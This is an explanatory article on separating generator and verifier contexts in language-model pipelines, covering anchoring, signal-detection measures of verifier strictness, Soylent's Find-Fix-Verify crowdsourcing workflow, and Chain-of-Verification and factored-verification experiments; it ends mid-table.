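# Context separation between generator and verifier calls in language-model pipelines

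## What a verifier call can see, and how its judgment is measured

In a language-model pipeline with context separation, one request to a model produces an answer, a text, a piece of code or an action, and a second request, often to the same model, checks that work. The developer withholds from the second request some of what the first contained or produced, hoping to keep the maker's account of the work from swaying the checker. Crowdsourcing projects had one worker write and another check before language models existed. Without the maker's account, a checker may get better at telling good work from bad, but this is easy to confuse with a checker that only complains more or less often about everything.

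The generator is the model call that produces the work, and the verifier is the call that judges it. Papers also call the verifier a judge, monitor, reviewer, checker or auditor.

### What a call carries with it

A language model takes in text and continues it. In one model call, a program sends the model a request and gets text back. The call's context is all the text the model can draw on while it produces the reply. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory", as distinct from the text used in training. The context includes the developer's standing instructions, every earlier message, the latest question, attached documents, the results of any tools, and the reply itself as it grows.

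Nothing else persists from one call to the next, because answering a request does not alter the model. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as "stateless", which means that the program sends the whole conversation with every request. OpenAI describes its own text requests in the same terms. In a chat, the model therefore receives a transcript that grows with each turn. Both companies also offer to store the transcript, so that the program sends only the new message and a reference to the old ones. Their servers then supply the earlier text to the model, and OpenAI still bills it as input.

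When a model checks its work "in the same conversation," the check is a new call with the generator's transcript in its context. A check in a fresh context is also a new call, but the only parts of that transcript it carries over are those someone deliberately passes on. The model can be the same in both cases.

Developers can also edit transcripts. Anthropic lets them insert turns attributed to the model that it never wrote. An experimenter can therefore put someone else's essay in the model's turn, or move the model's reply into the user's message, to test whether a text's position matters apart from its content.

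Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply, and whether a later call receives that reasoning depends on the model. According to Anthropic, the interface keeps earlier reasoning in the conversation by default on recent Claude models and strips it out on older ones. OpenAI does not expose its models' raw reasoning, but developers can request a summary, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*. A verifier call made in the same conversation as the generator may therefore receive the generator's reasoning on one model and not on another, and a developer who wants to show a verifier the full reasoning may be unable to get it.

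### One patch and what surrounds it

Suppose a user asks a coding model to remove customers with closed accounts from the monthly export, but to keep any who still owe money. The generator opens a few files. It reasons that closed accounts have a closing date, and that the code doesn't need to check for empty customer records because an earlier step removes them. It then writes a patch (a set of changed lines) that drops every customer with a closing date, and reports that the export now handles closed accounts correctly and that all tests pass. The patch is tidy but wrong, because it also drops customers who still owe money.

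A developer who sets up a review of this patch has seven things to show or withhold.

| Material | In the example | What the verifier loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The patch | The object of the check; it can only answer questions about the task, or do the task itself, and leave the comparison to a later step |
| Rationale (the generator's written reasoning) | The note that an earlier step removes empty records | The reasons for odd-looking choices, and the spot where a wrong inference came in |
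| Conversation | Files opened, failed attempts, side remarks by the user | Facts established along the way, and wishes the user added late |
| Original request | Leave out closed accounts, keep debtors | The standard to judge by |
| Earlier scores | "8 out of 10" from a first review | Another opinion, and a record of faults already found |
| Author's name | A particular model, or a named engineer | A hint of how reliable such work tends to be |
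| Author's description | "Handles closed accounts correctly, all tests pass" | A guide to what changed, and a claim to test |

The request is the most important input for a verifier to have. A verifier with only the patch can detect a crash, a contradiction or a misleading variable name. It cannot detect that the exception for debtors is missing, because code that drops every closed account would be correct if the user had wanted that. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, treats withholding the request as a separate choice from withholding the conversation, on the theory that a reviewer without the stated goals has to judge the work on its intrinsic merits. But Song still asks the verifier in the artifact-only prompt whether anything is missing, and without the request it can answer only by guessing the work's purpose. In an experiment, moving a review to a fresh context and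 passing along only the draft removes both the conversation and the request, so either removal could explain a change in the result.

Withholding the generator's rationale can lead a verifier to raise false alarms, but it can also help it catch real errors. A course text from Panaversity gives the example of a fresh reviewer who asks why the code lacks a null check (a test for an empty value), not knowing that the author considered one and decided against it. In the export example, a verifier without the rationale may well flag the missing check for empty records. The flag is a false alarm if the earlier step removes all of them. But if that step misses a few, the flag identifies a real error, which the verifier might have dismissed after reading the generator's confident note.

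### Anchor or evidence

People who recommend a fresh context are mostly concerned about anchoring, in which a value or answer already seen influences a later judgment. UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, a set of course slides, contrasts asking a model whether it missed anything in the change it just made with giving only the change to a new call. In the first case, the generator's earlier choices are still in the context, and agreement with them "is the easy continuation". On this view, every item in the table above except the draft and some statement of what it should do risks biasing the verifier.

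It is equally natural to expect a verifier to judge better when it is shown more material, because that material is evidence. For example, a rationale can expose the exact step that went wrong, and a test log shows whether the tests passed.

Anthropic's guide to its coding tool, Claude Code, draws on both. It recommends a reviewer in a fresh context that receives the changed lines and the criteria but not the reasoning behind the changes. It also tells developers to have the model show evidence, such as test output, instead of asserting success. These recommendations are compatible if assertions can be cleanly separated from evidence. UT Austin makes the same distinction and recommends passing on files, patches and tests, not a retelling of the chat. But a rationale usually mixes the two. "An earlier step removes empty records" is an unsupported claim, and it also points to the file that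 a careful verifier should open. Whether including the rationale helps probably depends on the material and on whether the verifier can check it, and saying much more than that would require testing.

Removing the generator's transcript might also help a verifier simply by shortening its context. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the context grows. To rule out this explanation, an experiment needs a comparison that replaces the transcript with unrelated text of the same length.

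### A different model, or a tool, is a different remedy

A fresh context removes the generator's words but doesn't change the model's training. If a model has wrongly learned that some library function returns its results in sorted order, that error is present in every context. UT Austin's slides on cross-model verification separate these two problems, using a fresh start from the work itself to address anchoring and a different model to address the blind spots that a family of models shares.

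Developers often switch the verifier to a different model and separate its context from the generator's at the same time, so it is hard to tell which change helped. A different model also brings a different level of skill, as Song points out, so a gain from a stronger verifier is little evidence about the effect of separating contexts. The two changes are independent in principle, since a different model can read the generator's entire conversation and the same model can start with a fresh context.

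A verifier can also use tools such as a test suite, a compiler or a comparison of screenshots, whose results do not rest on a model's opinion. Anthropic recommends such checks wherever they exist, but they can still reflect the generator's mistakes. If the generator wrote the test for the export and the test checks only that closed accounts are gone, it passes even if the export has other errors. Giving a verifier tools can also accidentally undo the context separation, because a verifier that can open the project's files may find the generator's description in the change history.

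### Detection, false alarms and strictness

To measure a verifier, an experimenter gives it items already known to be correct or faulty and counts those it flags as faulty. The detection rate, *H*, is the share of faulty items it flags, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of correct items it flags. Neither rate means much alone, because a verifier that flags everything has a perfect detection rate and one that flags nothing has no false alarms. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) treats the pair as the minimum needed to interpret any change in false alarms.

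Signal detection theory converts the pair into two numbers that are more useful, one for discrimination and one for strictness. It assumes that each item gives the verifier some amount of evidence of a fault, and that the verifier flags the item when the evidence passes a cut-off. Faulty items give more evidence on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, and each follows a bell curve of the same width. Discrimination is the distance between the two curves, and strictness depends on where the cut-off is.

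The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below its middle, so *z*(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation up, so *z*(0.84) is about 1, and *z*(0.16) is about −1. The conversion matters because percentages bunch up near the ends: going from 84% to 98% takes about as large a shift in the evidence as going from 50% to 84%. With it,

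$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}.$$

The first number, d-prime, is the distance between the two curves. It is zero when the verifier flags faulty and correct items at the same rate. The criterion *c* is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A high *c* means that the verifier needs a lot of evidence before it flags anything, so a stricter verifier has a lower criterion. The signal detection term for a high criterion is "conservative", meaning slow to assert a fault, but Mazaheri and Mazaheri caution that this is leniency toward the work under review.

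In a hypothetical case, a verifier reviews 1,000 patches, 800 of them faulty. The developer then reruns the verifier on the same patches after changing its context.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags among 800 faulty patches | 400 | 672 |
| Flags among 200 correct patches | 32 | 100 |
| *H* | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| *F* | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy (share of right verdicts) | 56.8% | 77.2% |
| d-prime | 0.99 | 0.99 |
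| Criterion *c* | 0.50 | −0.50 |

Accuracy has risen by 20 points, but the verifier is no better at telling faulty patches from sound ones. It flags more of both, which raises accuracy because most of the patches were faulty. A verifier that flagged all 1,000 regardless of content would score 80%, better than either column. If only 200 of the patches had been faulty, with the same *H* and *F*, this change would have lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 56.8%.

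A shift in strictness can still be useful. When a missed fault does far more harm than an unnecessary second look, the verifier in the right-hand column is better. But rewording the review prompt may produce the same shift with less work than rebuilding the pipeline. Anthropic notes that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some even in sound work. The case for separating contexts is much stronger if it raises d-prime.

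Other summary figures need similar care. Balanced accuracy, the average of *H* and 1 − *F*, does not depend on the mix of items, and in the example it stays at 67%. But it does depend on strictness. With d-prime held at 0.99, it falls from 69% at a criterion of 0 to 57% at a criterion of 1.5. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is calculated only from flagged items and tends to be higher for lenient verifiers. From right to left in the table, it rises from 87% to 93% while the verifier misses 272 more faults.

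When *H* and *F* come from independent samples, the standard error of a change in d-prime is exactly twice that of a change in *c*, as Mazaheri and Mazaheri point out. A study can therefore detect a change in strictness (*c*) but miss a change of the same size in discrimination (d-prime), so "no significant change in d-prime" is weak evidence that discrimination did not change.

Some verifiers return a list of findings instead of a verdict, as in Song's experiment. Such a list gives no count of correct items to divide by, so *F*, d-prime and *c* cannot be calculated. The usual substitutes are precision, recall (the share of known errors that the review found) and F1, the harmonic mean of the two. F1 can also change when only strictness has changed. The experimenter has often planted the known errors, and in that case a reviewer that correctly reports a different defect gets a lower score.

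## Separate workers for writing and checking in crowdsourcing

In crowdsourcing, a program splits a job into small tasks and posts them on a marketplace such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where strangers complete them for a few cents each. The person paying can't tell in advance which workers are careful, so researchers arranged the tasks so that workers could catch each other's mistakes.

Find-Fix-Verify is the arrangement most like a generator and a verifier. Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) built it into Soylent, an add-in for Microsoft Word that paid workers to shorten or proofread text the user had selected.

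### Find-Fix-Verify

Bernstein and colleagues found that, as a rule of thumb, about 30% of the results from open-ended tasks were poor. They describe two extremes of effort, the Lazy Turker, who does the least that will earn the fee, and the Eager Beaver, who does too much. One Lazy Turker, asked to proofread a school essay full of errors, inserted a single character. An Eager Beaver who was asked to reword a phrase replaced one adjective with a string of ten synonyms. Workers also introduced new errors. In paragraphs about *Of Mice and Men*, one shortened the title to *Of Mice* and another changed the novel to a film. Such errors compound when one worker's output becomes the next worker's input.

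To shorten a paragraph, Soylent goes through three stages:

1. Find. Ten workers independently mark at least one passage that could be shorter. The program keeps any passage that at least 20% of them agree on, so two out of ten is enough.
2. Fix. Five workers each rewrite the marked passage. They can read the whole paragraph but edit only that part of it. They also say whether the passage could go altogether.
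3. Verify. Five new workers see the different rewrites side by side, with the changes from the original highlighted. Each picks at least one rewrite with serious spelling, grammar or style problems and at least one that changes the meaning. A majority vote removes the bad ones.

For proofreading, the Verify workers vote for the best correction instead. In both cases, Soylent bars everyone who took part in Fix from voting in Verify, so nobody can vote for their own work.

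Find and Fix are separate steps mainly to stop the Lazy Turker from correcting the easiest error and ignoring the rest. Limiting the edit to one passage gives the Eager Beaver less room to make unrequested changes, and Verify is meant to catch the bad rewrites that still get through.

### What the voters caught

Bernstein and colleagues tested the shortening service on five texts, from a blog post to dense technical writing, and labelled each of the 126 suggested rewrites as grammatical or not.

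| | Ungrammatical rewrites | Grammatical rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by Verify | 19 | 15 |
| Kept by Verify | 18 | 74 |
| Total | 37 | 89 |

The detection rate was therefore 51% and the false-alarm rate 17%, which gives a d-prime of about 1.0 and a criterion of about 0.46. The voters could tell good rewrites from bad, but not very well, and they tended to be lenient. They made 33 wrong decisions out of 126, or 26%. (The paper prints the divisor as 137, but its percentage fits 126.) Keeping every rewrite would have been wrong 37 times, so the voting stage barely improved accuracy. It did reduce the ungrammatical share, from 29% of all rewrites to 20% of those kept.

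These rates may be a little unfair to the voters, who were also checking for changes of meaning. Some of the 15 "false alarms" could be grammatical sentences with the wrong meaning. However, the instructions required each voter to pick something bad even if every rewrite was fine. That makes voters stricter regardless of who they are or what they have seen, although the majority rule works against this.

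The proofreading results look better. Across five texts with 49 errors, the Find workers caught 33, while Word's grammar checker caught 15. Workers then suggested 62 corrections, 28 of them ungrammatical, but the winning corrections fixed 29 of the 33 errors. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that workers are much better at verifying than at writing. But choosing the best of several corrections is easier than judging each one, since it takes only one good candidate and a voter who prefers it. In the shortening task, where voters had to judge individual rewrites, they missed about half of the bad ones.

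Shortening cost $1.41 per paragraph on average, of which $0.55 went to Find, $0.48 to Fix and $0.38 to Verify. Proofreading cost $3.40, because the test paragraphs were so poorly written that workers marked far more passages. A typical shortening took about two minutes of work, plus 18.5 minutes of waiting for workers to accept the tasks.

The ban on voting for one's own work is a sensible precaution, but none of this evidence isolates its effect. Bernstein and colleagues measured how well strangers vet each other's edits, but they report no version in which the fixers judged their own rewrites, so we can't tell how much worse the fixers would have done.

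The division of labour also caused some errors. In one technical paragraph, two workers edited neighbouring passages without seeing each other's cuts, and one removed a parenthetical while the other removed the main phrase. Workers also lacked the author's knowledge. They didn't recognise the term GUI, so they couldn't see that the author meant "GUIs", and they changed triple dashes that another author evidently liked. Adding a checker doesn't help with errors like these if the checker has no more context than the previous worker.

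### When workers see earlier attempts

A Verify worker is a different person from the fixer but still reads the fix, and reading it may sway their judgment. *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes* (Little, Chilton and colleagues, also 2010) tested a similar situation. It compared an iterative process, in which each worker sees what earlier workers produced, with a parallel process, in which everyone works alone. The workers produced answers rather than verdicts, but someone who receives another person's transcription and has to decide which words to change is doing much of a checker's job.

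| Task | Workers per item, in each process | What iterative workers saw | Iterative | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe 30 images | 6 | Best description so far | 7.9 out of 10 | 7.4 out of 10 |
| Name 6 invented companies | 6, with five names each | All names so far | 6.4 out of 10 | 6.2 out of 10 |
| Transcribe 12 blurred passages | 16 | Latest guess for each word | 65% of words right | 62% of words right |

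Other workers did the rating in the first two tasks, and nobody could rate descriptions of an image they had written about. For the blurred passages, a program took the most common guess for each word and compared it with the original text.

On average, seeing earlier work did no harm. The gap for image descriptions is statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but it seems to be due to length. Iterative descriptions averaged 336 characters, compared with 241 for the other process, and raters preferred longer ones. Adjusting for length removed the gap. The gap for transcription could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.73).

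The average does not measure how varied the names were. For an online chat company, the first worker in the iterative process suggested five names that all contained "chat", and so did the next two workers. In the parallel process, only three of the fifteen corresponding names contained the word. Names in the iterative process improved as the list grew, and by the last round they averaged 6.7, compared with 6.2 in the parallel process. But the best name came from the parallel process for four of the six companies.

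The blurred text gives the clearest example of anchoring. One passage began "Please do not touch anything in this house." By the eighth worker, the iterative transcription began "Please do ask anything you need", and the rest also made some sense. Eight more workers barely changed it, and the final version had 30% of its words right. Several people working alone deciphered nearly all of the passage, so it was legible enough. A worker on a different passage complained that with words already filled in, "it's hard to see anything else."

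This evidence comes from one passage out of twelve and one comment, so it shows that anchoring can happen here but not how often. Still, the early guesses persisted even though all sixteen workers were different people and none had written those guesses or had any reason to defend them. Using separate people therefore does not protect a checker from a plausible wrong answer on the page.

The iterative process also distorts the vote, because a guess counts again each time a worker leaves it unchanged. If the fourth of sixteen workers makes a guess that nobody changes, it gets thirteen of the sixteen votes, though perhaps only one person read the word that way. In the parallel process, a guess gets a second vote only when a second person arrives at it independently. Little and colleagues calculated how each process would do with a perfect selector, which would pick the right word whenever anybody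 had guessed it. The order reversed, with 76% for the parallel process and 71% for the iterative one, though this gap could also easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.64). If it is real, independent attempts contain more right answers, but someone or something still has to recognise them.

### A different person and a fresh call

A fresh model call is only partly equivalent to a new crowd worker, because a Verify worker differs from the fixer in several ways at once. She has no memory of writing the rewrite. She also gains nothing if it passes, whereas a fixer might, because workers whose work is rejected can lose access to later jobs, as Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues (2023) note in *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*. And she learned English in a different place, so she may recognise an error that the fixer doesn't know is an error.

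A fresh call to the same model has no memory of writing the text, but it lacks the different knowledge that a separate worker would bring. A fixer who believes that "alot" is a word would approve it again even if she had forgotten writing it. The financial motive has no obvious counterpart in a model call, so that part of the case for the ban doesn't carry over.

| Verifier | Free of the writer's memory or transcript | Different knowledge from the writer | Sees the proposed fix |
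|---|---|---|---|
| Soylent's Verify worker | Yes | Yes, to a degree | Yes |
| Same model, same conversation | No | No | Yes |
| Same model, fresh context | Yes | No | Yes |
| Different model, same conversation | No | Yes, to a degree | Yes |
| Different model, fresh context | Yes | Yes, to a degree | Yes |
| Same model, fresh context, draft withheld | Yes | No | No |

A different model in a fresh context is closest to Soylent's Verify worker. The last row, where the verifier doesn't see the draft, has no counterpart in Soylent's Verify stage. It is more like the parallel transcribers, who each read the blurred text themselves while a program compared their answers. If the main danger is that the verifier sees a plausible wrong answer, as with the passage that stuck at 30%, withholding the draft is the only option in the table that removes it.

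Soylent also relied on several voters, whose benefit is harder to reproduce with model calls than it looks. Suppose each of five voters is wrong 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 16% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is wrong 30% of the time and the extra four votes add nothing. Real crowds fall in between, as the trouble with "GUI" suggests. Unless the developer varies the prompts, five calls to one model differ only because the model picks its words with some randomness. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues stress that this randomness is not the same as diversity among people, and that designers have to produce variety on purpose.

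Researchers have since used models in place of crowd workers. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?*, tried to replicate whole crowdsourcing pipelines with them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues reviewed 68 papers on crowd workflows and 39 on chains of model calls, and found mixed evidence on verify stages. In some studies, having the model check its own response in an added step improved the results. In others, the model tended to agree with its earlier output even when that output was wrong, and those researchers proposed debate between several calls instead. But a model judging a debate was more likely to side with a debater built on the same model. A fresh context alone might not remove such a preference, because a judge can have it without having written any of the arguments.

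The same review suggests that crowd workers may be more prone to anchoring than models when comparing options. If so, the blurred-text result overstates the danger for a model that reads a draft. The suggestion is tentative and based on models from 2023 or earlier, so it is a reason to test models directly rather than assume they behave like crowd workers.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recommend passing along only as much context as the task needs, mostly for coherence and clear instructions rather than to avoid anchoring. One crowdsourcing study in their review found that extra context from the person requesting the work helped early on, while the content was poor, but did harm when it came later or when the content was already good. A verifier usually comes late in the process, which would be a reason to tell it little. But too little context can also cause mistakes, as it did when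 Soylent's workers changed those triple dashes.

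## Chain-of-Verification: answering check questions without the draft

A verifier that never sees the draft can't judge it directly. The parallel transcribers in Little and colleagues' experiment each did the whole task again instead. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) proposed a method that takes less work in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. To reduce hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, a model turns the draft into factual questions and then answers them in a context that doesn't contain the draft.

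### From draft to revision

The method uses the same model for every step. Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate it with a request to name politicians born in New York City, which ChatGPT got wrong.

1. Draft. The model receives the request and lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, Michael Bloomberg and others.
2. Plan. The model receives the request and the draft, and writes questions that test the draft's claims. Where was Hillary Clinton born? Where was Donald Trump born? Where was Michael Bloomberg born?
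3. Answer. The model replies that Clinton was born in Chicago, Trump in Queens (part of New York City) and Bloomberg in Boston.
4. Revise. The model receives the draft together with the questions and answers, and writes a new list. Trump stays, Clinton and Bloomberg disappear, and the new list also includes Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

A model can put Clinton on the list and still correctly answer that she comes from Chicago, because a question about one person is easier than a request for many names that all fit a condition. In one of the paper's tests, only about 17% of the listed names were right, while the model answered about 70% of the questions about individual names correctly. That gap is a reason to ask check questions whether or not the draft is hidden. Hiding the draft is meant to stop the model from repeating a false claim just because it has already written it.

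The variants of the method differ mainly in step 3.

| Variant | What the answering call contains | What the revising call contains |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | The request, the draft, the questions and the answers so far; this call also writes the questions | The draft, the questions and the answers |
| Two-step | All the questions and the answers so far | The same |
| Factored | One question | The same |
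| Factor+revise | One question | The same, plus the verdicts of a separate cross-check |

Every call also contains a few worked examples, because the model in the experiments, Llama 65B, had not been trained to follow instructions. In the factor+revise variant, the model does the cross-check in an extra call for each question. It receives one fact from the draft, the question and the answer, and labels the fact consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent.

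The answering call therefore receives neither the original request nor the draft. Leaving out the request does less harm here than in the export example, because the planning call has already turned it into questions. The planning and revising calls both receive the draft, so only the answers are written without it. The cross-check and revision prompts label those answers "From another source", although the same model wrote them.

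### What hiding the draft added

Llama 65B dates from early 2023, so its scores are of historical interest. Two tests asked for lists. The Wikidata test had 56 requests for people of a given profession born in a given city, and the harder Wiki-Category test had 55 requests for things like Mexican animated horror films. For MultiSpanQA, the model had to answer 418 questions from memory, each with several short answers. For biographies, the metric was FActScore, the percentage of stated facts that an automatic fact-checker could support.

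| | Wikidata, precision | Wiki-Category, precision | MultiSpanQA, F1 | Biographies, FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | not tested | not tested |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 63.7 |
| Factor+revise | not tested | not tested | not tested | 71.4 |

Precision here is the share of listed names that are right, rather than the share of a verifier's flags.

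On Wikidata, asking check questions with the draft still in view raised precision by 0.12. Removing the draft raised it by another 0.07, and then giving each question its own call lowered it by 0.04. On Wiki-Category, the same three changes raised precision by 0.03, 0.06 and 0.01. The benefit of separate contexts on the list tasks therefore came from removing the draft, and isolating the questions from one another added little or nothing. On Wikidata, however, most of the total improvement came from asking the check questions with the draft still in view.

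These differences come from a small number of names. Multiplying the reported averages by the 56 Wikidata requests gives about 33 right and 165 wrong names across all the drafts. After the joint check, 23 right and 55 wrong names remained. The two-step variant left 21 right and 38 wrong, and the factored variant left 21 right and 44 wrong, so the apparent advantage of two-step over factored is six wrong names.

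The same counts give a rough estimate of whether the check discriminated better or only became stricter. If revision only deletes names, which isn't quite guaranteed, the joint check flagged 67% of the wrong names and 31% of the right ones, and the two-step check flagged 77% and 36%. D-prime, which measures discrimination, then rises from 0.94 to 1.11, and the criterion, which is lower for a stricter check, falls from 0.04 to −0.18. Removing the draft made this check somewhat stricter, but with only 33 right names, the rise in d-prime could easily be chance.

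On Wiki-Category, by contrast, the joint check kept 16 or 17 of the roughly 30 right names in the drafts, while the two-step and factored checks kept 28 or 29. If those counts are correct, the checks that couldn't see the draft were much better at keeping right names. But the counts don't match the paper's precision figures. The table lists 0.50 right and 0.52 wrong names per request for the two-step variant, which gives a precision of 0.49, not the reported 0.21. The factored row is off by a smaller amount. If the errors are in the wrong-name counts, both variants left slightly more wrong names than the joint check did, about 1.9 per request compared with 1.7, but were still better at telling right names from wrong ones.

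The MultiSpanQA results weakly support that reading. Precision was 0.50 for both variants, but recall rose from 0.42 in the joint variant to 0.46 in the factored one, so hiding the draft on this benchmark kept more correct answers without increasing the share of wrong ones.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of seeing the draft. The joint variant writes its questions and answers in one pass, so it may also ask different questions, and its context is longer. Dhuliawala and colleagues do not include a variant that replaces the draft with unrelated text of the same length.

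A later test on chemistry was less encouraging. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) tested the four-step method, without tools, on four models asked for molecular formulas, formation energies and crystal space groups. About a quarter of the formation energy answers used a typographic minus sign that the grading program misread. With that corrected, the error rate was 29.5%, against 31.3% without the method, which the paper reports as no improvement. Check questions can help a model use a fact that it knows but failed to apply. If the model never learned a formation energy, though, an independent second guess will usually be wrong too.

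### Questions that carry the claim

The wording of a check question can pass part of the draft to the answering call. "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" includes the draft's claim about her birthplace, while "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" leaves it out. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared kinds of question on the Wiki-Category test, again measuring precision.

| Kind of question | Joint (draft visible) | Factored (draft hidden) |
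|---|---|---|
| Fixed yes/no template, "Does X answer the question" | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Yes/no, written by the model | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Open, written by the model | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The model's open questions did better than its yes/no questions when the draft was hidden, but the question type made no difference when the draft was visible. Leakage would produce this pattern, because a yes/no question reveals nothing new to a verifier that already has the draft. The gap is only 0.03 on 55 requests, so it is weak evidence by itself.

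Some examples from ChatGPT were clearer. When the researchers asked for the birth date of the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida, it correctly gave 29 July 1957. When they asked whether he was born on 27 July, it said yes. It also agreed that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston, then named the hospital in Washington where he was born. Anchoring or a general tendency to say yes could equally well explain these replies. An open question avoids both problems because it doesn't suggest an answer.

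Open questions can still contain assumptions from the draft. One of the paper's sample questions, about when the Mexican-American War started and ended, includes no dates but implies that the war happened. If a draft had invented a war, a similar question would imply that it was real, and the answering call might supply dates for it.

The planning call can also produce a question that tests the wrong fact. In another of the paper's examples, the draft mentions the American annexation of Texas in 1845. The check question is when Texas seceded from Mexico, the answer is 1836, and the cross-check is supposed to detect an inconsistency. But Texas seceded from Mexico in 1836 and joined the United States in 1845, so both statements are true and the flag would be a false alarm. A cross-check that compares the two dates could easily miss that they belong to different events.

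### Putting the answer next to the draft again

A blind answer is useful only when compared with the draft, so the cross-check must include part of the draft. In the list tests, this comparison happened implicitly during revision. In the biography test, making it a separate step raised the score from 63.7 to 71.4, whereas moving from the joint to the factored variant had raised it by only 2.9 points.

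The higher score did not come from cutting more text. Combining the scores with the average number of facts gives these approximate counts per biography:

| | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor+revise | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The explicit cross-check kept more good facts than the factored variant and also removed more bad ones. It was therefore at least as important as hiding the draft, even though its prompt includes the draft's claim. No variant applied the cross-check to answers from the joint call, so the experiment doesn't show whether it needs answers written without the draft to work.

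The cross-check also can't determine which of two conflicting statements is right, because both come from the same model. If the model gives the wrong birthplace when answering the question, the mismatch counts against a name that belonged on the list. Roughly 30% of individual answers in the Wikidata test were wrong, so this must have happened fairly often, and it may explain why some correct names disappeared.

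### Separate subquestions and a misleading hint

Dhuliawala and colleagues took the word "factored" from *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), in which a model breaks a question into simpler ones. To decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, for example, it asks when each band formed. In the one-context version, the model writes the subquestions and their answers in a single pass, with the original question in its context. In the factored version, each subquestion goes to a fresh call, and a final call receives the original question and the collected answers. The researchers compared both versions with ordinary step-by-step reasoning on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, using a model with the same base as Claude 1.3.

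They also repeated the questions with a hint in which the user says they think a particular wrong option is correct but would like to hear the model's view.

| | Step-by-step reasoning | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the hint | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Points lost to the hint | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |
| Accuracy with the hint (by subtraction) | 64.7% | 56.5% | 72.6% |

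The last two columns come fairly close to isolating the effect of separating contexts. Separation lowered the score by 3.8 points when there was no misleading hint and raised it by 16 when there was one. Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question, which probably explains some of the loss. The comparison isn't perfect, since the factored version writes its subquestions in batches and revises the list as answers arrive. It also doesn't test the effect of drafts directly, because the misleading text came from the user.

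Separate contexts did not completely remove the effect of the hint. The calls that plan the subquestions and choose the final option still use the original question, so the hint can affect the choice of subquestions and the weight given to their answers. A different bias, in which the correct option in every worked example was "A", produced no clear difference between the three methods. Their accuracy changed by −1.2, −2.8 and +2.1 points, and the researchers attributed the gain to noise.

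The researchers also planted a mistake in the reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed. This test is relevant to the last step of any such pipeline, where a model can ignore the answers it has collected. The final answer changed for 9.6% of questions with step-by-step reasoning, 28.7% with subquestions in one context and 33.6% with subquestions in separate contexts. Most of the increase came from the question-and-answer format, which both subquestion versions share.

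### Checking a summary one claim at a time

A verifier can also check a draft without writing questions about it, either by splitting the draft into claims or by regenerating a single reasoning step and comparing the two versions. *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) splits summaries into claims. A separate call receives each claim with the source document and judges whether the document supports it. The call does not receive the rest of the summary or the verdicts on the other claims.

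To get a probability that the whole summary is correct, George and Stuhlmüller multiply the probabilities for its *n* claims:

$$P_{\text{summary}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_{\text{claim}_i}.$$

The formula assumes that errors in different claims are independent. It also makes false alarms accumulate. If the verifier wrongly flags 5% of correct claims, a summary with ten claims, all correct, has about a 40% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Longer summaries therefore get a stricter check even if the verifier treats each claim the same way. A threshold set on separate training data can compensate for this on average with GPT-4, which gives graded probabilities, but ChatGPT gave only a yes or no for each claim.

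The test used 4,000 items from HaluEval, a collection of documents with both faithful summaries and subtly false ones. With ChatGPT, separate calls reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for a single call that listed and checked every claim. The comparison helps in deciding whether to split up a check, but it doesn't test blinding, since the verifier had the claim in both cases. Separate calls also allow more reasoning per claim. The advantage may shrink with better models, as GPT-4 reached 76.2% with the method and 75.5% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

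The checks were also used to revise summaries of eight paper abstracts. Reported hallucinations per summary fell from 1.26 to 0.69 for GPT-4 and from 2.32 to 1.43 for Claude 2. George and Stuhlmüller reviewed about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts and agreed with all of the "supported" ones but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones.

With claim-by-claim criticism, reported hallucinations fell from 1.55 to 0.51. They rose from 1.55 to 2.13 in the baseline, where GPT-4 criticised the whole summary at once and then revised it. The difference may not be due to splitting alone, because the baseline prompt also demanded "VERY harsh long and detailed" feedback. A critic given that instruction may invent faults, and revising a summary to fix invented faults can easily make it worse.

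The size of the improvement depended heavily on which model did the counting. These are the reported hallucinations per summary for summaries written by ChatGPT:

| Critic | Counted by ChatGPT | Counted by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.89 |
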